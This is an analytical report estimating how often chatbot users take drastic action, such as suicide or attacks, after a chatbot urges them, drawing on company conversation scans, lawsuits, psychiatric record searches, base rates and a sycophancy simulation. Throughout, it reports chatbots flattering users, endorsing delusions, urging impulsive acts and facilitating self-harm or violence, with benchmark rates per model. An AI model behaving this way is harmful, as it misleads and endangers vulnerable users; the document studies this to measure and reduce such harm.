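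No attacks or suicide attempts appear in the summaries of users' actions. That isn't strong evidence that there were none, because each summary covers only about 50 cases and software tends to leave out rare events when it condenses cases into a paragraph.

Users generally asked for the replies that caused trouble, with questions such as "what should I do?" Anthropic concludes that they were giving up their judgement voluntarily rather than being passively manipulated. This fits undirected conversation, since nobody had set Claude up to push users into decisions such as ending a marriage. But a person who asks what to do leaves the answer to the chatbot, so their asking doesn't show that they would have acted the same way without it.

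### Why the figures could be too low or too high

Sharma and colleagues say their figures for distortions that had happened are probably a lower bound. Their software analysed one conversation at a time. If a user sent a message on Claude's advice and regretted it the next day, the software could not link the regret to the advice unless the user mentioned it in the same chat. People who never realise they have been misled don't express regret either. Opus also had instructions to answer "unknown" when the evidence was unclear.

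The first screening step also discarded some relevant conversations, about 12% of those that the full process rated moderate or severe in a test on 5,000 conversations. Correcting for that would raise 0.018% only to about 0.020%, so these discarded conversations matter much less than the regrets that users never mentioned.

Classification errors could push the figures in the other direction. To check Opus's ratings of potential, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, but an error of one level can turn a moderate rating into a severe one. Moderate reality distortion occurred in about 1 conversation in 245. If Opus had mistakenly rated a tenth of those conversations as severe, these mistakes would make up more than half of the conversations it called severe.

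Some errors are obvious. For example, the scale for users who treat Claude as an authority also flagged users who did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master".

The researchers did much less testing on the checks for distortions that had actually happened. They adjusted the checks' instructions until Opus agreed with them on a handful of real examples. They argue that false alarms must be uncommon, because otherwise the scan would have turned up many false cases.

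The argument shows that false alarms are rare among all conversations, but they could still be common among the flagged ones, which is the problem in OpenAI's footnote. If Opus wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, about 130 of the 270 cases it found, nearly half, would be false.

The published confidence interval for those 270 cases is narrow, at 0.016% to 0.021%, but it accounts for sampling error and not for mistakes by the classifier. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise. The true rate of regretted acts is probably higher than 0.018%, because people so often keep quiet about their mistakes, but this is a judgement about how people behave that the scan can't confirm.

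### Why users' ratings don't reveal the problem

The researchers ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. The rate was below average when users had acted and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted a false belief. A company that relied on complaints would therefore miss many of the people its chatbot had misled.

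Sharma and colleagues tested whether training might reward such conversations by using a preference model, a program that grades a chatbot's replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were about as disempowering as the average reply, so on these prompts it wasn't pushing Claude towards or away from such replies.

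In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started leaving ratings. The trend is a reason to repeat the scan, but it doesn't show that chatbots are becoming more harmful.

### A rate per conversation is not a rate per user

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude seriously risked distorting the user's view of reality, whether or not the user was mentally ill.

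Converting a share of conversations into a share of users requires knowing how the flagged conversations are spread among users. Suppose people average five conversations with Claude a week. If every flagged conversation came from a different person, 0.076% of conversations would mean 0.38% of users. If a few heavy users accounted for most of them, the share of users could be well below 0.076%. Anthropic's study doesn't track individuals, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

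Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion. This assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies. None of the deaths and attacks described in the earlier sections involved Claude, so its rates may be a poor guide to those of the chatbots that were involved.

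### What neither scan measures

OpenAI counted signs of distress in users' messages, and Anthropic looked for users who mentioned, in the same conversation, what they had come to believe or do. Neither company followed users after the chat ended. If someone reads a chatbot's encouragement, closes the app and kills himself, there is no later message for the software to find. The worst outcomes are therefore among the least likely to appear in Anthropic's count, and actions like sending an ex-girlfriend a text and regretting it are among the most likely.

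For the same reason, the large gap between the number of flagged users and the number of reported cases doesn't show what share of people resisted a chatbot's urging. Most of the flagged users may never have received any.

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and studying several conversations from the same person. This would reveal more messages that users regretted sending, and perhaps some dangerous changes to medication. To measure deaths and attacks, researchers would also need to match outside sources, such as coroners' findings or police records, to what the chatbot wrote beforehand.

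## Known cases, missed cases and the yearly rate

Nobody keeps a register of chatbot users who come to harm. Psychiatric Times (2025) found no systematic monitoring of such harm and accused chatbot companies of failing to report it openly. The known cases come from journalists, a support group, courts, a consumer agency and clinicians, and their totals measure different things.

### What each total counts

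In November 2025 the New York Times reported nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Most of these cases are little help in estimating how often users take drastic action, because a person can have a crisis without taking any. Some of the hospital stays may have followed suicide attempts, but the totals don't show how many.

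The most cited count comes from the Human Line Project, which Etienne Brisson founded after a relative went to hospital with a delusion involving AI, according to VICE's *The Human Line Project Is Basically AA for People Addicted to AI*. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. A delusional spiral counts as a case even if the person took no drastic action. People come to the group themselves, so the total depends partly on how many have heard of it.

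Chandra and colleagues also cite at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits linked to serious delusional spirals. They took these figures from press reports, and the death count doesn't separate cases where a chatbot told someone to die from cases where it merely agreed with a delusion.

By the autumn of 2026, press reports and court filings had described at least 22 chatbot users who died after conversations that relatives, police or journalists connected with the death. Seventeen of them had used ChatGPT. The count is loose because it includes the Las Vegas bomber and two women in Surat, India, who according to police had used ChatGPT only to look things up. It leaves out the people users killed.

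Lawsuits are another possible measure of the number of cases, but an imprecise one. OpenAI alone has faced more than 20, including the twelve that a California judge combined. The deaths of Soelberg and his mother led to two suits, and the Florida State shooting led to at least three. Allan Brooks sued over a delusion that led to no drastic action.

The US Federal Trade Commission had received 200 consumer complaints that mentioned ChatGPT by August 2025, according to WIRED. Most were about ordinary problems such as subscriptions, but at least seven alleged severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises.

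Clinicians see people who never contact a journalist or a lawyer. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times for a January 2026 article, summarised in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI.

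A forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges the year before, and said that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. That proportion can't be applied to violent crime in general, because forensic psychiatrists mostly see defendants whose sanity is in doubt. Intensifying a delusion is also closer to validating it than to urging someone to act on it. Still, if one psychiatrist saw two such defendants in a year, there have probably been many more attacks than the handful reported in the press.

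### Two searches of psychiatric records

Hospital records can contain cases that nobody has publicised. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched 10.7 million clinical notes from the psychiatric services in a Danish region of about 1.4 million people. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients who had been in contact with those services between September 2022 and June 2025. The group looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings of the two. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers then judged whether each note was compatible with harm from a chatbot.

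They found 38 such patients, or about 1 in 1,400. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. The criteria were broad enough to include patients who had only asked a chatbot about suicide methods, though a chatbot that answered would be giving information rather than urging them to act. Privacy rules prevented the group from describing individual patients, so the study can't show how many of the 38, if any, took drastic action. According to the notes, 32 patients had used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to ease loneliness.

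Østergaard called the 38 only "the tip of the iceberg", according to Aarhus University's *New research*. He also thought part of the increase over time came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots. Nobody had asked the patients systematically about chatbot use, and the researchers warned against reading their result as a rate.

If only a tenth of the 54,000 patients had ever used a chatbot, the 126 whose notes mention one would be about 2% of those users. Staff are more likely to write about a chatbot that features in a delusion than about one used for homework, so they probably recorded more than 2% of the harmful use, but nobody knows how much more.

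Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reported a second, larger search in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for AI-related words in the notes, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read those patients' notes. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700 of everyone whose records they searched. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode.

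The rates in the two studies are fairly similar. The 28 patients are 0.013% of those in the Vanderbilt study, and the 11 patients with delusions are 0.020% of those in the Danish study. Bergson and colleagues write that the Vanderbilt figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, but this comparison means little because their figure covers patients over more than three years. They also describe the 0.013% as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but the 215,712 patients include everyone in mental health care. Dividing by only the patients with psychosis would give a higher rate.

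The Vanderbilt result is most useful as a check on the public totals, because one medical centre found nearly a tenth as many cases as the Human Line Project had gathered worldwide.

### Asking people about their friends

In 2025, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander surveyed his readers without telling them the subject, and 4,156 replied (*In Search Of AI Psychosis*, Astral Codex Ten). The main question was whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. "Close" meant family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends. About 1.7% said yes, and together they reported 77 cases.

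Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends, which gives:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 / 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,100

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. To test the method, he also asked his readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%.

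The test suggests that 150 is a reasonable number of contacts. It can't show that people notice a friend's delusion as reliably as they know his name, and Alexander acknowledges that his estimate covers only cases that friends could see. Respondents may also overcount, because someone who knows a dramatic story about an acquaintance may be tempted to include him among their closest friends.

Sixty-six of the readers' descriptions were clear enough to classify.

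| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic illness before the chatbot | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors; odd ideas but mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factors; now fully psychotic | 6 |
| Not really psychosis, such as a romance with an AI | 6 |

Alexander's strict definition includes only the six people who became fully psychotic with no known risk factors. They are a tenth of the 60 relevant cases, so he put the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year. He intended both rates as order-of-magnitude estimates, and neither measures what the friends did.

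The survey allows an estimate of ascertainment, the share of real cases that are recorded. Among 800 million users, Alexander's loose rate would mean 80,000 cases a year and his strict rate 8,000. The Human Line Project's 300 cases would be 0.4% of the total at the loose rate and 4% at the strict rate. The Danish records give a similar result, since 11 patients with delusions among 1.4 million residents would scale up to about 6,300 among 800 million people, and 300 is about 5% of that.

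These comparisons are crude, since neither Danes nor the friends of one blogger's readers represent chatbot users worldwide. But both methods suggest that the public record contains at most about one in twenty delusional spirals.

### Why most cases never come to light

The evidence is usually in a private account. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital in London with insomnia, confusion and delusions of grandeur. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot going back three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. Without the phone, the hospital might have treated her without learning about the chatbot. In another case, the parents of a 29-year-old American woman who killed herself discovered her long conversations with ChatGPT only five months after her death.

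Doctors may not ask patients about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients disclose their use but not what they wrote. This is a serious gap because the grades depend on the wording.

The companies have the logs but don't know who later died or went to hospital. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames much of the public's ignorance on the companies' deliberate secrecy.

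Deaths are easier to detect than delusions because they lead to official inquiries and give relatives a reason to search the person's phone. Even so, most could remain unknown. To take invented figures, if relatives got into the account after half of these deaths, recognised the urging in half of those, and made a fifth of the recognised cases public, only 5% of the deaths would become known cases. Deaths like Bowen Wan's are especially easy to miss because they look like the natural result of an illness.

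Cases also take time to become public. Wan's parents sued eight months after she died, and Christian Faith Madison's family sued after a year. So the count for the most recent twelve months is bound to rise.

### Why some cases count twice or shouldn't count

Press coverage reveals cases but can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, based a review of AI-related delusions on 20 press accounts because no clinical reports existed when he began, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*. The article adds that some researchers think the press exaggerates AI's role in causing psychosis. Most reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment, according to another review, *Characterizing the spiral*, so it is often unclear whether the person had a new illness, an old one or just a strange belief.

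Some lists contain entries that are not individual people. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* numbers the publications it covers as cases, so its "Case 21" is an expert letter and its "Case 22" is a review article. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) enters the whole Danish study in its incident monitor as a single event. Adding up entries would therefore count 38 patients as one, and a quick reader might mistake the 54,000 patients in its summary for victims.

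The same person can also appear on several lists. A newspaper investigated Brooks's case, he is a plaintiff, and Chandra and colleagues use him to illustrate the kind of case the Human Line Project collects. Moore and colleagues recruited some of their 19 participants through that project. The seven patients the Vanderbilt psychologist described may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt records. Lawsuits add another bias, because plaintiffs' lawyers have reason to blame a death on the chatbot.

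Adding the totals would therefore be a mistake. But over-counting affects the rate of delusions less than missed cases do. If a third of the Human Line Project's cases were duplicates or errors, 200 would remain and the rate would fall by a third, while including missed cases could raise it tenfold or a hundredfold.

### Working out the rate

The calculation itself is simple:

rate = known cases / (ascertainment × users × years)

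Dividing the number of known cases by the ascertainment (the share of all cases that become known) gives an estimate of the total number of cases. The table covers one year and uses ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The heavy-user rows assume that every case came from the most active 1%, or 8 million people.

| Known cases and users | If every case is known | If a tenth are known | If a hundredth are known |
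|---|---|---|---|
| 300 delusional spirals, all users | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 14 deaths, all users | 1 in 57 million | 1 in 5.7 million | 1 in 570,000 |
| 300 delusional spirals, heavy users | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 270 |
| 14 deaths, heavy users | 1 in 570,000 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 |

Some evidence supports treating heavy users separately. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. Not all cases involve heavy users, as Thongbue Wongbandue's short exchange with a Meta chatbot shows.

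The user figure needs two corrections. ChatGPT averaged only about 540 million weekly users over the twelve months to October 2025, which would change the first result from 1 in 2.7 million to 1 in 1.8 million. But some of the cases may involve other chatbots, whose users the figure leaves out. Mills Rodrigo notes that Google claims more than 750 million active users for Gemini alone. Many of them must use ChatGPT too. Both corrections matter much less than the choice of column.

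### Which cases meet the test

The table includes beliefs as well as acts, and it includes some deaths that no chatbot urged. Ten cases meet the test for consequential compliance if the allegations are true: Chail, the Belgian user of Chai, Setzer, Wongbandue, Raine, Torres, Madison, Shamblin, Gavalas and Wan. Eight of these people died, so only eight of the 22 deaths on the loose list meet the test.

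Even these ten vary in strength, and Setzer's, Torres's and Wongbandue's are the most debatable.

Three other cases might qualify, all involving ChatGPT. Dennis Biesma, an IT consultant in Amsterdam, came to believe that his chatbot character had become conscious and spent €100,000 on a company to share her with the world. When he said he wanted 10% of the market, the chatbot told him this was entirely possible, according to Antena 3's *Când chatbotul devine periculos*. Losing that much money is arguably drastic. Biesma also went to hospital three times and attempted suicide, but nothing in the account suggests that the chatbot urged the attempt.

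In the second case, a 19-year-old American died of an overdose in May 2025. ChatGPT had encouraged his dangerous drug use more than once, though it is less clear that it encouraged the combination that killed him. In the third case, the mother of a 24-year-old Canadian woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts. That case is hard to grade without the messages.

### The rate with the latest counts

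We don't have a later total for the Human Line Project. If the total had doubled to 600 while ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, then assuming every case is known, the rate would be 1 in 2 million, little different from before.

For deaths and urged acts, counting only the cases that involved ChatGPT and dividing by ChatGPT's use gives a better rate. Five of the ten cases involved ChatGPT (Torres, Raine, Madison, Shamblin and Wan), and the three possible additions would bring the total to eight. The table uses the 1.6 billion person-years from November 2023 to October 2026, a period that covers all of these cases.

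| ChatGPT cases | If every case is known | If a tenth are known | If a hundredth are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 deaths after use of any kind | 1 in 94 million | 1 in 9.4 million | 1 in 940,000 |
| 8 drastic acts, including the doubtful ones | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 5 drastic acts that meet the test | 1 in 320 million | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 3.2 million |

These are rates per person-year. If the 1% of people who use chatbots most accounted for 1% of the person-years and for all five cases that meet the test, their rate would be between 1 in 3.2 million and 1 in 32,000.

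Four of the five acts took place between April and July 2025, before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. If every case is known, the rate over the twelve months to October 2025 was four cases in 540 million person-years, or 1 in 135 million, more than twice the three-year average. The following year accounts for over half of all the person-years but only one case, Wan's. ChatGPT may have become safer, but families may also not yet have sued over more recent cases.

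Chance also matters when the count is this small. If such cases occur independently, a count of five is compatible with a long-run average between about 1.6 and 11.7 (95% interval). This range does not account for missed cases.

For suicides and attacks, known cases seem most plausibly to be between 1% and 10% of the total. That share should be higher than for delusions because people investigate deaths, but a chatbot's urging is hard to detect without the chat log. If the 1% to 10% range is right, five to eight known cases imply a rate between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 32 million per person-year, or roughly 40 to 600 people a year among 1.2 billion users.

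This range could easily be too low for changes to medication. When a patient dies of a serious illness, hardly anyone would think to check whether a chatbot had advised them to change their medication, so the detection rate for deaths caused by such advice could be well below 1%.

### Why so many more users are flagged each week

In one week of 2025, OpenAI's scan flagged 1.2 million people for suicidal planning or intent, more than 80,000 for each of the 14 deaths cited a few months later.

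Missed deaths explain only part of this gap. Even if only one in a hundred such deaths were known, the total would be 1,400, still far fewer than 1.2 million. The gap exists mainly because the scan counted everyone who expressed suicidal intent. The count of urged suicides includes only people whom a chatbot encouraged, who acted on that encouragement, and who left evidence that somebody found.

This example uses invented percentages to show how the numbers could fit together. The total for a year is at least the 1.2 million people from one week. If ChatGPT urged 1% of those 1.2 million towards suicide, that would be 12,000 people. If 1% of the 12,000 acted on it, there would be 120 deaths, and if a tenth of those deaths came to light, there would be 12 known cases.

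Other shares would produce the same totals. If ChatGPT urged only 0.1% of the 1.2 million, and 10% of those people acted on it, there would again be 120 deaths and 12 known cases. The chatbot would then rarely urge anyone, but one person in ten would comply, whereas in the first version it often urges people on and almost all of them ignore it. Even a complete count of cases can't distinguish between the two versions, because it leaves out the people who were encouraged and did nothing.

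Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and scientists at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The study could help distinguish between the two possibilities. Everyone in it will already have a mental illness, so it won't give a rate for users in general, but it could show how often vulnerable people receive harmful advice and don't follow it.

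## How many would have acted without the chatbot

Some of the people who took drastic action after a chatbot urged them on would have done the same thing without it. An attributable case is one that would not have happened without the chatbot. Identifying one requires comparing what a person did with what they would have done if they had never used the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

When someone takes drastic action after using a chatbot, the timing is weak evidence that the chatbot influenced them. ChatGPT has so many users that some are bound to kill themselves, attack people or develop a mental illness soon after using it. Urging by the chatbot is better evidence, but it can result from the decision to act, because a person who has already decided to die may seek approval and a sycophantic chatbot will often give it.

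Timing complicates the definition. Chail booked his train on the day his Replika companion told him he could go early. If he would otherwise have gone a week later, the chatbot changed only the date of the crime. A week's delay can matter far more when someone is suicidal, because suicidal crises often pass, and someone who gets through one may live for decades.

A chatbot can be one of several causes. If avoiding either his divorce or a chatbot's flattery would have been enough to prevent a man's breakdown, the breakdown is attributable to both.

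### Deaths and illnesses to expect anyway

The base rate is how often something happens in a comparable population, whatever its chatbot use. For suicide, the main global figures come from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* puts the number of deaths that year at 727,000. The rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people after adjusting for age, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Rounding to 9 and applying it to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users of October 2025 gives:

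800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000 suicides a year

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 first-time cases of psychosis per 100,000 person-years, with a 95% interval of 22.0 to 31.7.

| Outcome | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Expected among 800 million users | Expected among 1.2 billion users |
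|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 9 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| First episode of psychosis | 26.6 | 213,000 | 319,000 |

These are the numbers to expect if chatbots had no effect. They are rough, because ChatGPT's users aren't representative of the world's population. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and few of them kill themselves or use ChatGPT. Leaving them out would raise the suicide rate to about 12 per 100,000 a year, or 96,000 deaths among 800 million users. Suicide rates also vary by country. Euronews (2026) reported that the 2023 rate was 10.4 per 100,000 in the European Union and 18.8 in Lithuania.

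The psychosis rate is less certain. 79% of the studies came from Europe, and rates differed so much between places that Jongsma and colleagues put more weight on the variation than on the average. Even half the pooled rate would still mean more than 100,000 first episodes a year.

Journalists and courts have linked 17 deaths to ChatGPT in three years. With 72,000 suicides expected in one year, all 17 could easily be people who would have died anyway and whose families happened to look at their chats. If every bereaved family looked, many more would presumably find conversations about death.

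### Sam Altman's estimate

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Tucker Carlson in an interview that about 15,000 people a week kill themselves worldwide (Fortune, 2025). If 10% of them use ChatGPT, he reasoned, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and killed themselves anyway.

His inputs were slightly high. WHO's annual total of suicides works out to about 14,000 a week. ChatGPT had between 700 and 800 million weekly users at the time, or 9% to 10% of the world's population. At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, that gives 1,200 to 1,400 a week.

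The larger problem is that the calculation covers everyone who used ChatGPT for anything, even if they only wanted help with an email. Anywhere from a few to nearly all of them could have told it they were suicidal.

Altman concluded that "we probably didn't save their lives", which is a different failing from causing their deaths. If someone would have died even without using ChatGPT, the death isn't attributable to ChatGPT, though a better chatbot might have prevented it.

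### How a 5% change could go unnoticed

Base rates are also consistent with chatbots causing a great deal of harm. If ChatGPT raised its 800 million users' risk of suicide by 5%, there would be 3,600 more deaths a year, more than 250 times the 14 deaths that the press had linked to delusional spirals by early 2026.

The known cases point to a smaller effect. They imply very roughly 40 to 600 drastic acts a year urged by chatbots, among 1.2 billion users. If each were a suicide that would not have happened without the chatbot, chatbots would be raising users' suicide risk by 0.04% to 0.6%. But a chatbot could also do harm without urging anything or leaving anything incriminating in the log, for example by keeping a depressed man up all night or replacing the friend who would have noticed his state.

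National statistics would struggle to reveal even the 5% rise. The effect on a whole population depends on how many people use the chatbot:

rise in all suicides = share of people who use it × rise in users' risk

If 10% of people use a chatbot that raises their risk of suicide by 5%, total suicides rise by 0.5%. In the European Union, which had 48,370 suicides in 2023, that would be about 240 deaths. Chance alone moves the EU's count by about 220 in a typical year (the square root of 48,370), and between 2022 and 2023 the rate fell from 10.6 to 10.4 per 100,000 people, a drop of roughly 900 deaths. Even if a third of people in the EU used the chatbot, the extra 800 deaths would be smaller than that ordinary annual change.

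Global data are worse. WHO's latest suicide estimates stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, 97 countries that together account for about 61% of the world's suicides lack death records good enough to use directly, so WHO has to model their rates. Officials also often record suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

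A 5% fall would be just as hard to see. ChatGPT could be talking 3,600 people a year out of suicide, and those cases wouldn't lead to lawsuits. The Danish hospital records hint at such benefits. BGR's *Is AI Psychosis Real?* used the records as evidence against chatbots, because chatbots eased loneliness in only 32 of 54,000 patients. But the notes mentioned chatbots for only 126 patients, so the fair comparison is between the 32 who apparently used them constructively and the 38 with possible harm.

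If chatbots caused 5,000 suicides a year and prevented 5,000 others, the total number of suicides would be the same as without chatbots, but 5,000 deaths would still be attributable to them. Lists of cases can show that chatbots probably contributed to some deaths, but not whether fewer people would die without chatbots.

### A rational user who spirals

Other evidence concerns how a chatbot could cause harm. Chandra and colleagues built a simulation to test whether sycophancy can lead someone into a confident false belief even if that person reasons well. Their imaginary user wonders which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

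1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply reports one at random, accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to be made up.
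4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. She assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

In terms of odds, the rule for the last step is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

A report in favour of a claim therefore multiplies the odds on it by (3/5) / (2/5) = 1.5. Starting from even odds, a user who received twelve more reports for the false claim than for the true one would end up at about 130 to 1 in favour of the false claim, or more than 99% confidence.

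Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy. Almost no users spiralled with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it reached half when every reply was. Replies that are always sycophantic contain no information about the truth, so the user becomes sure of whichever claim she happened to favour first. An estimated 50% to 70% of real chatbots' replies are sycophantic.

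As a check, they replaced the sycophantic chatbot with one that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. The random chatbot caused fewer spirals at every level, so agreeing with users did harm beyond that of the false statements.

They also tried two remedies. In one, the chatbot could report only true evidence. This reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. In the other, users knew the chatbot might be flattering them and estimated how much as they went along. Far fewer spiralled, but moderate sycophancy still misled some of them. When most replies were sycophantic, users noticed and stopped trusting the chatbot. With both remedies together, spirals still became more common as sycophancy increased, because flattery is harder to detect when everything the chatbot says is true.

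The study involved no human participants, and its simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources to consult. She also starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the world is a simulation, which is already unusual. If she started at 1 in 1,000, she would need 29 more false reports than true ones to become convinced, instead of 12. She would also hardly ever state the false view, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly agree with the truth. The results are therefore most worrying for people who already half believe something false.

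The simulation also treats 99% confidence in a belief as the point at which someone might act dangerously, though many firm believers do nothing drastic. It makes it more plausible that sycophancy causes delusions, but we can't use it to estimate how many real users this happens to.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

An experiment on people could provide stronger evidence. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long randomised trial in the autumn of 2024. The idea came from a new voice mode so humanlike that early testers told it, "I'll miss you." Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference to well-being. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes and also had more emotional conversations, which sometimes included pet names or talk of AI consciousness.

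Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without it. The researchers randomly chose who would use voice, so a difference between the groups could have been attributed to voice. But participants decided how much to talk, so the link between heavy use and bad outcomes is only a correlation. Some people at OpenAI thought the trial was too small and poorly designed.

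The month-long trial of 981 people was certainly too small to measure any effect on drastic action. It covered about 82 person-years, in which we would expect 0.007 suicides and 0.02 first episodes of psychosis at base rates. A trial would need about 70 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% rise in suicides. Few organisations could reach that many people, and it would be indefensible to run an experiment to see whether more of them died.

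### The ChatGPT versions of spring 2025

OpenAI sometimes changes its chatbot for hundreds of millions of people at once. Such a change could serve as a natural experiment, in which an outside event exposes people to a possible cause for reasons unrelated to their health. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI admitted that the update had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and "urging impulsive actions".

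Before that, in March, Altman and other executives had received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. So the version that OpenAI withdrew can't have been the only one that encouraged grand ideas.

The clustering of four ChatGPT cases between April and July 2025 is some evidence that the models of that period were to blame. Those months accounted for only about an eighth of all ChatGPT use from late 2023 to October 2026. If the risk had been constant, the chance of at least four of the five qualifying cases falling in those months would have been about 1 in 900.

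That figure exaggerates the evidence, because the period stands out only once the dates of the cases are known. Journalists and lawyers also began looking for cases that summer, when recent ones were easiest to find. And none of the acts took place during the few days when the withdrawn update was in use. Adam Raine died earlier in April, and the other three cases came later. The explanation would have to be GPT-4o more generally, but people had been using it since May 2024, and none of the five cases comes from its first ten months.

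A proper analysis would need OpenAI's records of who used which version on which day, matched with hospital and death records. Even then, a rise in suicides would be hard to detect. At the base rate, about 870 suicides a week would be expected among 500 million users. A 5% rise would add 43, while the weekly count varies by about 29 by chance alone. First episodes of psychosis are three times as common, so a rise in them would be easier to detect, though people may not see a doctor until months after they fall ill.

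### Whether newer models still feed delusions

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models respond to the same users. It used 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, mostly with GPT-4o. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A judge model, GPT-5.1, then checked the reply for one of 16 kinds of behaviour. Every test used the real transcript, so the new replies never changed the conversation.

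The table gives the share of replies that showed each behaviour, for four of the 16. Each column uses a different set of conversations.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Facilitated violence | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 9.3% | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
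| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 4.6% | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 37.4% |

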